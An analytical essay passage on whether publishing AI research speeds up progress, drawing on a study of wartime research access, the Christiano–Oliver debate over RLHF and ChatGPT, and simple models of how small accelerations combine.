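Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by comparing groups that had depended on foreign research to different degrees. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research went to the Central camp, mostly to Germany, compared with 6% of American biologists' citations. The war affected both groups in many ways, but it cut the biochemists off from much more of the research they read. The estimates imply that the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. The full study followed 8,734 scientists,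 and the effect remained after controlling for war deaths.

Losing access to the top 1% of research reduced output at least twice as much as losing access to the top 3%. Output also fell most among the most productive scientists. A landmark paper that reaches a company's best researchers might therefore matter much more than the average paper.

The damage extended to technology. Iaria and colleagues searched 2.5 million American patents for words that scientists had introduced, such as "magnetron", which appeared 9,638 times. Scientists who had relied on leading research from the other camp introduced fewer words that later appeared in patents. This method can find links that citations miss. For example, a 1972 patent on equipment for recording brain waves cites no scientific papers, not even those of Hans Berger, who founded the field.

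This is good evidence that access to research matters, and it avoids some of the problems of asking people to guess. Iaria and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier studies, including work by Mansfield, that linked science and industry without an outside event to change the supply of science. But a 30% fall in output does not convert directly into a delay in months. If scientists worked at 70% of their former speed, a 12-month project would take about 17 months, but some of the missing papers may never have appeared. The war also cut off conferences and a whole body of literature for years, whereas the absence of the ReAct paper would have removed one document.

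The comparison between biochemists and biologists is easier to transfer to AI. If Google DeepMind holds back certain papers for six months, as the *Financial Times* reported, researchers could compare its rivals' progress on topics where the rivals had relied heavily on its papers with their progress on other topics. The researchers would have far fewer companies to study than Iaria and colleagues had scientists, and much of the companies' output would be secret. Employees would also carry ideas between companies during the embargo, which was much harder between Germany and the United States in 1917.

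### The dispute over RLHF

Paul Christiano has tried to estimate how much his published research sped up AI. At OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT. Some people concerned about AI safety argued that the research had made AI more profitable and so hastened the arrival of dangerous systems.

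In a footnote added to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a defence of his work, Christiano (2023) "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He was estimating the effect on the arrival of powerful AI in general, not on the release date of ChatGPT.

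Christiano mainly argued that others would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. He also thought that companies had good alternatives, such as training a model to imitate good conversations. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a convenient and widely available assistant when the public did not realise how good language models had become. He expected people to notice by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, which came three and a half months after ChatGPT. However, OpenAI also used RLHF to train GPT-4, so a version without it might have made less of an impression.

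A commenter whom Christiano calls Oliver strongly disagreed. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had the same effect as investing about $10 billion in AI research. He also pointed out that no company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system between the two releases. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

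The lack of other RLHF systems is some evidence that the idea would have taken a long time to spread. But the companies without one could already read OpenAI's papers, so they had failed to adopt a published method rather than to discover an unpublished one. Perhaps they did not think RLHF was worth the trouble until ChatGPT showed that it was. If so, the product may have sped up adoption more than the papers did.

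Once Oliver and Christiano put numbers on their claims, their views were closer than they had seemed. Oliver estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he would probably accept that. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI closer by one to four weeks, while Oliver estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Oliver thought the extra money would go to especially relevant research and saw some chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified competition between companies.

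They differed more about RLHF itself. Oliver credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, or at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought a ChatGPT trained only on good examples would have had a very similar effect, so RLHF would account for very little of his estimate of one to four weeks.

Two comparisons might have settled this disagreement, but both were confounded. One was between two of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002, which was trained without a reward model, and its successor, text-davinci-003, which was trained with one. Christiano judged the improvement modest. But OpenAI had trained the earlier model on outputs that people had rated highly, so it had already benefited from human feedback, and the two models may also have differed in their other training data.

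The other comparison was with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so erratically that Oliver called it "economically unviable". He took this as evidence that RLHF had been essential, relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without it. Christiano's side replied that Microsoft had probably trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself more than other models trained without RLHF. Sydney also searched the web, which gave users more ways to provoke it.

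Neither man could know how long another company would have taken, and even people inside a project find such times hard to judge. Christiano says two of his own schedules at OpenAI were about 2.5 times too optimistic. In the rediscovery model, an error of that size would mean that five teams each need 60 months on average instead of 24, which raises the expected acceleration from 1.4 months to 7.3.

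Christiano's figures are still useful because they show which assumptions produce a small estimate. His argument is fairly convincing for an idea that many people could find and few companies need yet. It is less convincing for the size of ChatGPT's effect, where he had to estimate how investors and rival companies would have behaved. Oliver raised his estimate by half after reading how quickly ChatGPT had gained users, which suggests that neither set of numbers had a firm basis.

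### Whether small accelerations add up

Publishing an idea can do harm even if someone else would soon have found it. If each of 100 discoveries depended on the one before, and publication shortened the wait for each by three days, the last would arrive 300 days sooner. Research seldom proceeds in a single sequence, however, so the total time saved depends on which discoveries rely on others.

Suppose one paper describes a harness and another describes a training method. Each idea becomes available in month 9 if its paper comes out and in month 12 otherwise. The table gives the product's release date in two situations.

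| Papers published | Product needs both ideas | Either idea is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| Harness paper only | Month 12 | Month 9 |
| Training paper only | Month 12 | Month 9 |
| Both | Month 9 | Month 9 |

Suppose two papers together made a product available three months sooner. If the product needs both ideas, withholding either paper would delay it by three months, so adding the two estimates would give six months, although the papers together saved only three. If either idea is enough, withholding one paper would cause no delay, but withholding both would delay the product by three months. Each researcher could then truthfully say that publishing their own paper made no difference, even though their combined decisions did.

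Christiano raised a similar issue in the RLHF discussion. He objected that if ChatGPT, GPT-3, Google's decisions and many other causes each received as much credit as Oliver gave ChatGPT, the total would far exceed the variation in AI investment they were meant to explain. One reply gave the example of two founders who would each have failed without the other, so each can claim credit for the whole company. Another pointed out that the squares of independent effects add up, so a hundred independent causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical variation of $\sqrt{100} \times 10$, or $100 billion, not $1 trillion. Oliver's estimate was therefore less extravagant than it first appeared.

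A time saving can persist or shrink after the first product comes out. If the speed of progress depended only on how capable AI already was, a field that was one month ahead would stay one month ahead. That month would make a larger difference to capability as progress sped up, lengthening time horizons by about 10% when they doubled every seven months and 21% when they doubled every 3.6 months. But progress also depends on chips and power stations, which may arrive on the same dates regardless. Christiano argued that slowing AI down now would lead to faster progress later, as people realised what they had been missing and spent more. If so, some of the time saved by an early acceleration would later be lost.

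Anthropic acts as if disclosure can help its rivals. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Any company might say this about its trade secrets, and material from inside a leading laboratory may have been much harder to rediscover than a typical university method. Still, Anthropic knows more than outsiders about what its competitors lack, so its decision is some evidence against the view that rivals would soon discover everything themselves.

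A paper may have its largest effect by changing what other people work on. Suppose it saves only 1.4 months on its own idea but persuades four more teams to join the one already pursuing the next idea. If each team alone would need 24 months on average, the average wait falls from 24 months to 4.8. OpenAI's announcement of o1 may have had this effect on DeepSeek, which already had a training algorithm but gained a reason to pay for a large training run. However, the additional teams would otherwise have worked on something else, so their discoveries there will be delayed.
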